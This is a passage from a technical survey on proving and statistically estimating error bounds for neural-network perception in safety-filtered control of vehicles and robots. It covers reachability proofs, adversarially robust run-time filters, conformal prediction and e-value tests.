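One study divided the aircraft's offset and heading into 16,384 cells, computed the smallest and largest steering angle for each, and used these angles to work out which cells the aircraft could reach next. The aircraft provably stays on the runway from any offset if its initial heading error is reasonably small. From any position on the runway with a heading error below 10°, it gets close to the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for states near the edge in which the aircraft points outward.

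This proves that the whole loop is safe but does not give an error bound for the network. The verifier could compute one from the same combined network by maximising the difference between the estimate and the true state in each cell, instead of the steering angle.

The proof holds only for generated images. Katz and colleagues measure the gap between generated and real images by computing, for each training image, the nearest image that the generator can produce for the same state. The distance is generally small but not zero, so the proof does not strictly cover even the training images. It could be extended to real images if every real image were within a distance r of a generated one for the same state, and pixel changes of that size moved the estimate by at most a. The error on real images would then be at most the verified error plus a. Katz and colleagues leave the combination of generated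 images and pixel noise to later work. The first condition covers all real images, so only samples can support it.

A poor generator also makes the proof easier. One of the generators that Katz and colleagues trained produced only views between the centreline dashes, so a network that failed whenever a dash was in view could have passed verification with it. They also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs from ±1 to ±0.8 because the outer values gave distorted images. This is reasonable, but someone has to judge which generated images are realistic enough to include in the proof.

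Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, applied the method to larger networks, including one with transformer layers, for a car that must brake before a stopped vehicle. They state that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world. Their main difficulty was that the analysis loses precision with each time step. For example, a car almost 60 m from the obstacle and creeping forward at up to 0.3 m/s moves at most 1.5 cm in one control step of 0.05 s, but the cells are 60 cm long. If the car is near the end of its cell, it may cross into the next one, and the analysis then assumes it could be anywhere in that cell. After about 100 steps, the car's possible positions in the analysis extend to the obstacle.

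With this step-by-step analysis, Cai and colleagues could not prove any of 10,000 cells safe for the convolutional network. When they analysed three steps at once, they proved 2,669 safe. They found collisions in simulations starting from another 3,463, and the remaining 3,868 were undecided. Running the controller 5 times a second instead of 20 reduced the undecided share from 38.7% to 3.5%, because the car moved further in each step. However, the slower controller braked slightly worse.

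Proving the perception premise separately avoids this problem, because the claim about the network concerns one image at a time and so no error accumulates over the steps. The barrier function accounts for the motion.

### Computing the possible states at run time

A verifier can also run while the machine operates. In *GUARDIAN*, Rober, Rose and How (2026) consider an attacker who may have changed every pixel by up to a known amount. The original image then lies in a box around the received one, and the verifier computes the range of the network's estimates over this box. GUARDIAN widens the range by the network's error bound on unaltered images, so the resulting set contains the true state. The filter lets the desired command through if it is safe for every state in the set. Otherwise it picks the command with the best worst case.

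In a simulation of the taxiing aircraft, pixel changes of up to 0.021 steered the aircraft off the runway when it had no filter. With the filter, it stayed on the runway, and each step took about 0.03 seconds to compute.

The set can be much smaller than a global bound implies. In another example, the estimator computes x̂ = 4/(1 + e^(−4y)) − 3 from a reading y. The same reading error of 0.1 shifts the estimate by about 0.4 near the lower edge of the safe set and by about 0.02 near the upper edge. GUARDIAN therefore kept the system away from the lower edge only. When the reading error rose to 0.2, an MR-CBF filter could no longer find a safe input.

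GUARDIAN assumes the network's error bound on unaltered images rather than proving it, and Rober and colleagues expect engineers to determine that bound by calibration after training. The verifier accounts only for the additional error the attack can cause. The safety theorem also requires a single control input and a direction of control that is safe for all possible states near the edge.

Another approach leaves the trained network unverified and checks each of its estimates against a certified set. *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2023) divides the states into regions and computes which pixels the runway can light up from each. At run time, for each region, the program blanks out all other pixels and checks whether the rest looks like a runway seen from that region. This identifies the region that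 contains the aircraft. If the network's estimate lies outside that region, the program outputs the region's centre instead.

The final error is at most 4L_hδ, where δ is half the width of a region and L_h is the Lipschitz constant of the conversion from image coordinates back to the aircraft's state. The theorem assumes that nothing else in the image looks like a runway and that no other object touches the pixels near the runway. The first assumption would fail at an airport with two parallel runways in view.

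Santa Cruz and Shoukry tested the method on a model runway with real 640 × 480 pixel images from an event-based camera, which registers changes in brightness. Preparing the 27 regions took about 9 hours. Both errors they report, 0.078 and 0.045, were within the bound. With their δ of 0.1, the bound is 0.4L_h. No two states in the tested range are more than about 0.35 apart, so the bound is informative only if L_h is below about 0.87.

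Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, extend this idea to a camera's full pose, meaning its position and orientation in three dimensions. From one image of a target with known geometry, such as a stop sign or standard runway markings, they compute a set of poses that must contain the true one. They first discard every group of poses that could not have produced the image, then use the positions of the target's corners to shrink the remaining groups. The guarantee holds for up to a fixed number of wrong pixels, provided that noise never erases the target's edges. A filter that accepts a set of possible states could use this set directly, without an error bound for a network.

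Researchers are actively developing *correct-by-construction* methods of this kind. Another example is *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026). *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) is about verifying the robustness of keypoint detectors, the type of network that finds the runway points in Li and colleagues' landing system. In 2023, Li and colleagues described their complete perception systems as "well beyond the capabilities of NN verification tools".

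### Two states with the same image

For some states no proof can succeed, because the claim is false for every possible network. Suppose two states a and b produce the same image. A network gives the same estimate z for both, and by the triangle inequality

‖a − b‖ ≤ ‖a − z‖ + ‖z − b‖

The two terms on the right are the errors at a and b. If both were smaller than half of ‖a − b‖, their sum would be less than ‖a − b‖, which contradicts the inequality, so at least one error is half the distance or more. A network minimizes the larger error by answering with the midpoint.

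For the corridor with two identical doors 3 m apart, this gives the minimum error of 1.5 m mentioned earlier, almost four times the tolerable 0.4 m. With five identical doors spaced 3 m apart, the first and last are 12 m apart, so the worst error is at least 6 m. A cart repaired for a bound of 1.5 m would still be safe, but it might stop 3 m short of the line.

Small differences between the images are of limited help. Suppose each door has a number plate that changes a few pixels. To be within 0.4 m of the truth at both doors, the network's two estimates must differ by at least 3 − 2 × 0.4 = 2.2 m. If changing those few pixels can shift the estimate by 2.2 m, dirt or glare on the plate could shift it as much. A network that passes a strict test of pixel robustness would have to ignore the plate, so its error would exceed 0.4 m at one door or both.

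### Missed detections

A detector may also miss the car ahead. The perception error is then undefined, because there is no estimate to compare with the true distance. If the controller treats the missing report as an empty road, it acts as if the estimated distance were infinite, and no finite ε bounds that error.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, model missed detections as random switching. The deviation x from the desired gap and speed obeys linear equations, and the controller receives

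y = C(i)x + D(i)ω

where ω is Gaussian noise and i is the current mode. In the simplest case there are two modes. In one the detector works, and in the other C is zero, so that y contains only noise. A continuous-time Markov chain governs the switching: in each short interval there is a fixed probability of changing mode, regardless of how long the current mode has lasted. The controller multiplies y by a gain that may depend on the mode.

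Let A(i) describe the closed loop in mode i and let q_ij be the rate of switching from i to j, with q_ii equal to minus the total rate of leaving i. Yan and colleagues prove that the expected squared deviation stays bounded if there are positive definite matrices P(i) with

A(i)ᵀP(i) + P(i)A(i) + Σ_j q_ij P(j) < 0 for every mode i

The matrices weight the deviation differently in each mode. The weighted square of the deviation may grow while the detector is blind, as long as the expected return to normal operation offsets the growth.

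For example, suppose a deviation shrinks at a rate of 1 per second while the detector works and grows at 0.5 per second while it doesn't, and the detector fails on average once per 5 seconds of normal operation. The condition then requires failures to last less than 0.91 seconds on average.

A bound on an average does not rule out an occasional collision. If failures last half a second on average, 1.8% of them last longer than 2 seconds. These longer failures happen about once every five minutes, and each multiplies the deviation by at least 2.7. If the expected squared deviation is at most 1 m², the probability of being 5 m or more off at a given moment can be as high as 4%. Yan and colleagues suggest using this type of bound for tasks in which the state must never leave a prescribed region, but it cannot ensure that.

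The model also assumes that failures occur independently of the state and the surroundings, but a real detector that misses a car in fog is more likely to miss it again while the fog lasts. In the two-mode case, the controller treats a missed detection as a deviation of zero and holds its course, whereas a cruise control that detects no car ahead would accelerate.

### Memory, other sensors and a narrower domain

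A controller with memory can use earlier images to tell identical places apart. In the corridor, each image shows the robot's position relative to the nearest door, and the distance travelled shows which door that is. This works if the distance error stays below 1.5 m. A robot with the 18% drift of the four-legged robot that Rober and colleagues tested could walk about 8 m without a usable image. Beyond that, it might pick the wrong door and misjudge its position by 3 m. Memory also doesn't help a robot switched on in the middle of the corridor.

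A controller can also use memory to compensate for missed detections. Suppose the braking car has 1.31 m of its distance margin left when the detector stops detecting a stationary obstacle. If the controller keeps using the last distance estimate, the margin is gone after 0.06 seconds at 20.5 m/s. If it keeps subtracting the estimated distance driven, with a speed estimate 0.5 m/s too low, the margin lasts 2.6 seconds. This assumes that the controller registers the failure, that it had detected the obstacle before, and that the obstacle stays where it was.

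An estimator that uses several readings is harder to verify than one that uses a single reading. One of the estimators in the GUARDIAN experiments uses the last three readings, which triples the number of inputs to the verifier. If the readings are images, the proof also needs a model of which sequences of images can occur.

A second sensor can supply what the image lacks, such as a radar for the car ahead or a radio beacon in the corridor. It adds cost and weight and needs its own error bound. Satellite positioning is one option, but Ladner and colleagues point out that it is open to interference. The new sensor must also provide information that the existing sensors don't. In another GUARDIAN simulation, a vehicle located itself by its distances to four landmarks. When most of the landmarks stood along one diagonal, attacks on the readings caused larger position errors than when they stood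 in a square, because several readings then carried much the same information.

The easiest remedy is often to narrow the domain to states and environments in which the claim holds. In the corridor, the domain could be limited to a stretch with only one door. For Yang and Rinard's network, it could exclude the cells with large error bounds. Narrowing the domain makes the machine less useful, and the controller has to keep the machine inside the smaller domain, just as the barrier function keeps it inside the safe set.

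The system also has to detect when the environment leaves the domain, for example when fog comes in. Yang and Rinard know of no practical way to decide whether their scene can produce a given image, but it is easy to check whether the image lies in one of the boxes from the proof. An image outside all the boxes cannot come from the modelled scene, so the machine can slow down or stop. An image inside a box may still come from outside the domain, because the boxes also contain images that the scene cannot produce.

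## Estimating the network's error from data

When a proof isn't feasible, an engineer can still collect images at known states and measure the network's errors on them. The largest error in the sample is only a lower bound on the worst case, because an unrecorded image may produce a larger one. An upper bound needs a further assumption. The engineer can assume that the error changes gradually from one state to the next, so that errors between densely sampled states can't be much larger than the measured ones. Or they can assume that future images come from the same source as the recorded ones, and estimate how often the error will exceed a limit.

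### Slopes from dense samples

The guarantee for the route-following machine depends on S, a bound on how fast the error grows with distance from a training point x_d. Dean and colleagues (2019) estimate S from extra samples packed densely around each training point. For each sample, they divide the change in error from x_d by the distance from x_d, and keep the largest quotient, Ŝ.

The steepest slope may lie between two samples. If every state within the radius r is at most ε from a sample, then

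S ≤ Ŝ(1 + ε/τ) + Lε/τ

Here L is a Lipschitz constant of the error near x_d, and the steepest slope occurs farther than τ from x_d. Between the steepest point and the nearest sample, the error changes by at most Lε and the distance from x_d changes by at most ε. The two corrections account for these changes.

Samples alone don't determine L or τ. A slope bound was attractive because it assumes less than a Lipschitz constant, but this estimate needs a Lipschitz constant too. Dean and colleagues note that estimating one requires several additional smoothness assumptions.

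The number of samples needed depends heavily on the unknown constant L. The machine with gain 1 had an error budget of 0.35 within r = 1, and its network had R0 = 0.05, so S may be at most 0.3. Suppose the samples give Ŝ = 0.2 and τ is 0.5. If L = 1, a spacing of about 0.042 is fine enough, which requires 24 samples per state variable. If L = 5, the requirement rises to 104. With three state variables, that is about 14,000 samples around each training point for L = 1 and 1.1 million for L = 5, and the engineer can't determine from the data which case applies.

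### From one reading to a whole region

*Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* derives its error bound for a regression method that is simple enough to analyse. For a new image, the method averages the position labels of all training images within a distance γ, giving closer images more weight. The labels come from a noisy sensor with error at most σ. For one fixed image, the estimate is wrong by at most

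γL_h + (σ/√s) · √(log(p²√s/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. The coverage s is the total weight of the nearby training images, p is the number of position variables, and L_h limits how fast the position changes with the image. With σ = 0.1, γL_h = 0.05, p = 1 and δ = 0.01, a coverage of 25 gives a bound of 0.1. The rule for planning training data in the MR-CBF paper has the same two terms but no logarithm, which here makes the noise term 2.5 times as large.

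This bound covers one image, or a finite list of images, chosen in advance. A moving machine sees images that nobody chose. To cover them all, the paper has the machine drive to uniformly random positions during training, proves a minimum coverage for every image from the region, and uses continuity to fill the gaps. With T training images, the bound for all positions within r of the origin is

γL_h + (σ/T^(1/4)) · (√2·L_g·r/γ)^(p/4) · (√(p·log(T²/δ)) + 1)

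where L_g limits how fast the image changes with the position. The probability now concerns only the training data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the training run produces a perception map that meets the bound on every image from the region, which is what the perception premise asks for.

With r, L_g and L_h all equal to 1 and the other numbers as before, a bound of 0.1 requires about 900,000 images for one position variable and about 140 million for two. If the designer picks the best γ for each T, the bound shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(p+4)), so halving it requires 32 times as much data for one variable and 1,024 times as much for the six variables of a full camera pose.

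Part of this data requirement comes from the proof, which uses a minimum coverage that grows with √T, although the number of random images near a given position grows with T. Using the faster growth would replace p + 4 with p + 2, but the data requirement would still grow exponentially with p. The bound also requires L_h, which the paper describes as difficult to measure, and it applies to this regression method rather than to a deep network.

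### Counting violations

Without a smoothness assumption, samples can still be used to estimate how often the network's error stays within a limit. The engineer fixes the limit, such as the cart's 0.4 m, draws n images independently from the operating conditions, and records the share whose error is within it. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this share exceeds the true rate by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). At a confidence of 0.999, t = 0.01 requires about 34,500 images, and t = 0.001 requires a hundred times as many, about 3.45 million.

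Hoeffding's inequality requires more images than necessary when violations are rare, because it has to hold for every possible rate. If 6,905 independent images contain no violations, the engineer can conclude with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. A higher rate would produce a sample with no violations less than once in a thousand attempts.

The 34,500 frames must be independent. A camera running at 20 frames a second records that many in 29 minutes, but neighbouring frames show almost the same scene, and half an hour of video from one sunny road gives little information about the network's error on other roads or in rain. Collecting more images also puts no limit on how large a violation can be.

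At 20 frames a second, a conformance of 99.9% leaves an expected 72 violations an hour. The chance that a ten-minute trip of 12,000 frames has none depends on how the violations cluster. If they occur independently, the chance is about six in a million. If all 72 come in a single 3.6-second burst each hour, it is roughly five in six. The burst may well be more dangerous, though, because a cart at 1 m/s moves 3.6 m during it, compared with 5 cm during one bad frame.

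A per-frame rate therefore gives no useful guarantee for a trip unless the engineer knows the pattern. The union bound holds for any pattern because it adds up the per-frame probabilities, but here the sum is 12, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. To promise that at most 1% of trips contain a violation, the engineer would need a per-frame rate of one in 1.2 million. Demonstrating that rate would take more than eight million independent images without a violation.

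It is far easier to treat a whole trip as one sample. If 688 independent trips contain no violation, the engineer can be 99.9% confident that fewer than 1% of trips contain one. This holds however the frames within a trip depend on each other, but the engineer needs to know the true state throughout every trip.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction reverses this calculation by starting with a permitted failure rate and computing an error bound. Suppose an engineer has recorded the largest perception error in each of 99 trips. If the next trip comes from the same source, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to 100 among the hundred values. There is a 95% probability that its rank is 95 or lower, which means it is no larger than the 95th smallest recorded value. That value is therefore the error bound for a permitted failure rate of 5%.

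In general, with n recorded scores and a permitted failure probability α, the bound is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. If k is larger than n, the bound is infinite, so 99 trips give no finite bound for any α below 1%. The only requirement, as Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) explain in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, is that the old and new scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this requirement. The method needs no knowledge of the network or of the shape of its error distribution.

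The 95% is an average over both the recorded trips and future trips. Another 99 recorded trips would have given a different bound, and the true coverage of a particular bound varies around 95% with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. An engineer who wants a guarantee for their particular bound can raise the target coverage by the Hoeffding term √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For α = 0.05 and a confidence of 1 − δ = 0.999, this takes at least 1,382 trips.

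The 95% coverage is also an average over everything that differs between trips, including the route, the weather and the starting state. A bound that always holds on nine trips in ten, and holds half the time on the tenth, in fog, has 95% coverage. If the machine operates only in fog, the bound fails half the time.

### A bound for each state

Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, avoid averaging over states by calibrating at each point of a grid. A simulator supplies many noisy readings at the same state, and conformal prediction turns the resulting errors into a bound E_j for grid point j. If every state lies within ε of a grid point, the error at any given state is, with probability at least 1 − α, no more than

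max E_j + (L_p·L_q̂ + 1)ε

L_p and L_q̂ are the Lipschitz constants of the sensor and the perception map, so the method still needs a smoothness assumption between grid points.

The controller is a measurement-robust filter with a margin Δ somewhat larger than this bound. It holds each input constant until the machine could have moved by the difference between Δ and the bound, then takes a new reading, so the margin also covers the motion between readings.

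VISION-SLS was later compared with this conformal method on the simulated racing car. The car drives along a corridor 1.5 m wide, and a network estimates its position and heading from noisy laser distance measurements. With α = 0.25, the error bound was 0.34 and Δ was 0.35. In 100 runs of 30 seconds each, 93% were safe, compared with only 16% with an ordinary filter.

The theorem does not explain this success; most of the errors that exceeded the bound must have done no harm. The theorem guarantees safety over m readings with probability (1 − α)^m. The car can move at up to 1.41 m/s and the difference between Δ and the bound is 0.01, so the update rule requires a new reading at least every 0.007 seconds. A run therefore takes over 4,200 readings, and the guaranteed probability of safety, 0.75 to that power, is practically zero. A guarantee of 99% per run would need an α of about one in 420,000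 and at least that many readings at every grid point, but the whole calibration set contained 12,500 readings.

Other researchers use conformal prediction with different controllers. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) applies it to an aircraft taxiing system with a finite number of states. Conformal prediction gives a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and a shield uses this set to restrict the available actions. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) combines conformal error bounds with an estimator that runs over time, but it assumes that the sensor's output is a known function of the state plus bounded noise, which is rarely true of a camera.

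### A bound for each region

Calibrating on whole runs avoids multiplying probabilities over thousands of readings. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng et al., 2025) also lets the bound vary with the state, since perception error can depend on it, such as when a camera image blurs more at high speed. The method divides the state space into M regions. A run's score in a region is its largest error while the state is there, and each region gets its own conformal bound with failure probability α/M. By the union bound, all M bounds hold throughout a new run with probability at least 1 − α.

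One bound per region needs much less data than one per time step, because there are few regions. For α = 0.05 and runs of 100 steps, one bound per step needs at least 1,999 recorded runs before every bound is finite. Five regions need 99 runs that visit each region, and a single bound for the whole run needs 19.

In the later paper, Geng and colleagues allow the regions to have different failure probabilities as long as these add up to α. A genetic algorithm chooses the boundaries and the probabilities together. It favours tight bounds in regions that the system visits often and early in a run, because early errors grow over the later steps of a reachability computation. An engineer who does this should set the final bounds with fresh runs, since boundaries chosen to make the bounds small on one set of runs tend to make them too small for new runs.

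A reachability tool then treats the bounds as certain and computes every state the system could reach. Geng and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that climbs a hill using camera images and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner. In both tests, the reachable sets were significantly smaller than those computed from bounds that vary with time rather than state. If the reachable sets contain no unsafe state, a new run is safe with probability at least 1 − α, a per-trip guarantee that a per-frame rate cannot give.

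### When the controller changes the data

Waite and colleagues require the recorded runs to come from the controller under analysis, and they leave other data to future work. This restriction is easy to break by accident, because people usually compute an error bound to put it into the controller, which then differs from the one that produced the runs.

Suppose a driver takes the cart towards its line 99 times and always stops a metre short. The camera works well on this stretch, and the conformal bound on its error is 0.1 m with 95% coverage. The engineer builds this margin into the safety filter, which now lets the cart approach the line. In the last metre, the boxes fill the picture and the camera's estimate x̂ is 0.3 m less than the true position x, so the bound has no coverage under the filter. The filter enforces u ≤ 2 − x̂ − 0.1, which is u ≤ 2.2 − x, and the cart can therefore stop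 up to 20 cm beyond the line.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example for errors in the plant model. The state must stay at or above zero. The model predicts x' = u, but the true plant obeys x' = −(1 + x)u, so a positive input lowers the state instead of raising it. All the calibration runs use a small negative input and are safe. The filter uses the conformal bound on model error from these runs as its margin. To satisfy the tightened condition, it applies a large positive input, which increases the model error and drives the state below zero. Under the paper's stated conditions, the probability of safety falls from 1 to 0. A larger margin makes the problem worse because the filter then applies a larger positive input.

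Their remedy is to change the margin in steps and collect new runs after each one. Let r be the current margin, q the error bound from runs with that margin, and κ a limit on how much the largest error in a run can change per unit change in the margin. The next margin r′ has to satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|

With r = 1, q = 0.6 and κ = 0.2, the smallest valid choice is 0.667 rather than 0.6. The extra 0.067 covers errors that the new controller may add. If κ is below 1/3, the margins settle near a value at which the margin and the error bound match.

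The same scheme could work for perception, with the largest perception error in a run as the score. But κ depends on how far a new margin can change the path and how much the error can differ along the new path. Bounding that difference again requires a Lipschitz constant of the network's error. In the scheme's formula, κ also grows exponentially with the length of the run, so the permitted steps may be tiny for long runs.

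Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues write that earlier conformal methods for perception-based control do not apply when the distribution shifts. Calibration at fixed states, as in the method of Yang and colleagues, is a partial exception. Its bound holds separately at every state on the grid, so it remains valid if a controller visits those states in different proportions, but not if the sensor noise or the surroundings change. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2025) likewise calibrate object detectors so that the guarantee survives a shift in the states a robot visits. For the gap between simulated and real images, the survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) points to robust versions of conformal prediction, which allow for limited shift.

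### Widening the margin on unfamiliar images

All these bounds come from data that resemble the conditions of use. ATOM-CBF, the method of Yun and Azizan, is meant for images unlike those data. It relies on a score Unc(y) that should be low for familiar readings and high for unfamiliar ones. They try two such scores. The first uses a deep ensemble, five copies of the network trained from different random starting points, and measures how much their estimates disagree. The second, SCOD, needs only one trained network and compares the curvature of its loss function at the new reading with a stored summary of the training data.

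The method calibrates the score on familiar data by finding, for each state variable, the largest ratio φ of the actual error to the score. During operation, φ·Unc(y) is the assumed error in that variable, and the length of the vector of these errors replaces the fixed ε in the MR-CBF condition. In the racing car test with SCOD, φ for the distance was 0.037 and the average score on familiar data was 4.3, so the assumed distance error was about 0.16 m. Scores on unfamiliar obstacles were roughly 2.5 times as high, which raised the assumed error to about 0.4 m.

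The car's network had learned to locate small round obstacles from laser scans. Yun and Azizan then put large squares, triangles and stars in its way, in 1,000 simulated runs per filter:

| | Ordinary CBF | ATOM-CBF with SCOD | ATOM-CBF with ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 18.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reached the goal | 63.6% | 96.1% | 33.7% |
| Got stuck | 18.4% | 3.9% | 66.3% |
| True distance within assumed error | not applicable | 20.6% | 70.3% |
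| True angle within assumed error | not applicable | 54.4% | 99.99% |

In a second simulation, a four-legged robot trained on clear images of a sphere encountered a cube in fog. Using the ordinary filter, the robot collided in 97 of 100 trials. Using either version of ATOM-CBF, it never collided.

These are large improvements, but the widened margin is not guaranteed to contain the error. With SCOD, the true distance lay outside the assumed range about four-fifths of the time, so the safety proof's assumption about perception failed on most readings and the proof did not apply. The car stayed safe anyway, perhaps because many of the errors were in a harmless direction. Yun and Azizan describe their assurances as empirical and point out that a conformal guarantee would not hold on unfamiliar data either. Their method assumes that the ratio of error to score is no higher on unfamiliar images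 than on familiar ones, which cannot be verified using familiar data.

Yun and Azizan also discard calibration readings whose scores are far from the average, to remove cases in which the score was unusually low but the error was not. When they kept nearly all of these readings, φ for the distance more than doubled and the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 96.1% to 28.3%. The filter is therefore useful partly because it ignores cases in which the network was wrong but the score did not indicate it.

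### Testing a margin while the machine runs

A machine that starts with a very cautious margin could reduce it as evidence accumulates. Standard statistical tests do not allow this, because checking the result after every step and stopping at the first favourable one raises the error rate above its nominal level. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) uses a test that stays valid no matter how often the result is checked.

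Their margins concern errors in the model of the plant. At each step, the controller compares the value of h that the model predicted with the value that occurred, and records whether the shortfall exceeded a candidate margin c. The hypothesis under test is that the probability of this is at least α at every step. The evidence against it starts at 1. After each step, the test multiplies the evidence by

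1 + λ(α − Z)

where Z is 1 if the shortfall exceeded c and 0 otherwise, and λ is a chosen gain. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, a good step multiplies the evidence by 1.05 and a bad one by 0.55. If the hypothesis is true, the evidence does not grow on average, and a theorem called Ville's inequality says that it ever reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20. A run of 62 good steps takes it past 20, and the margin c is then certified at a confidence of 95%. The steps need not be independent, and the controller may change along the way.

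A certificate shows only that the risk was below α at some step in the past. To use the margin now, Trakas and colleagues assume a known limit on how much the risk could have risen since then, based on how far the state, the input and the disturbances have changed. Until a certified margin passes this check, the controller uses a large margin that they assume is safe.

They simulated a robot in a maze, with 200 runs for each setting and a permitted risk of 30% per step. The risk of the chosen margin never exceeded this limit. Two adaptive methods that control only the long-run frequency of violations exceeded it at least once in 99.5% and 65.5% of runs. In one setting, the best version of the test cut the average margin to 52% of the cautious one and the average journey from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds. However, a limit of 30% per step is loose, and the bound on leaving the safe set adds up over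 time. With the 20% error level from that setting, the bound stops being informative five steps after the earliest possible certificate.

Much of the test would carry over to perception. It would record a violation whenever an estimate's error exceeded the tolerable error. Dependence between consecutive video frames would no longer be a problem, because the test allows for it. For α = 0.001, a confidence of 0.999 and λ = 0.5, the test would require 13,819 frames without a violation, or about 11.5 minutes of video at 20 frames a second. Each violation would halve the evidence and require about 1,400 further frames.

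The main obstacle is obtaining the true state. Trakas and colleagues assume that the controller observes it at every step, but a machine relies on a camera because it lacks that information. The test would therefore suit trial drives with a second, more accurate sensor on board. The limit on how fast the risk can rise would also be harder to justify for a camera than for a plant, where Trakas and colleagues derive it from bounds on the equations of motion and the disturbances. The camera's limit would have to cap how much more likely a bad estimate can become from one image to the next, and low sun or a wet road can change that likelihood within a single frame.
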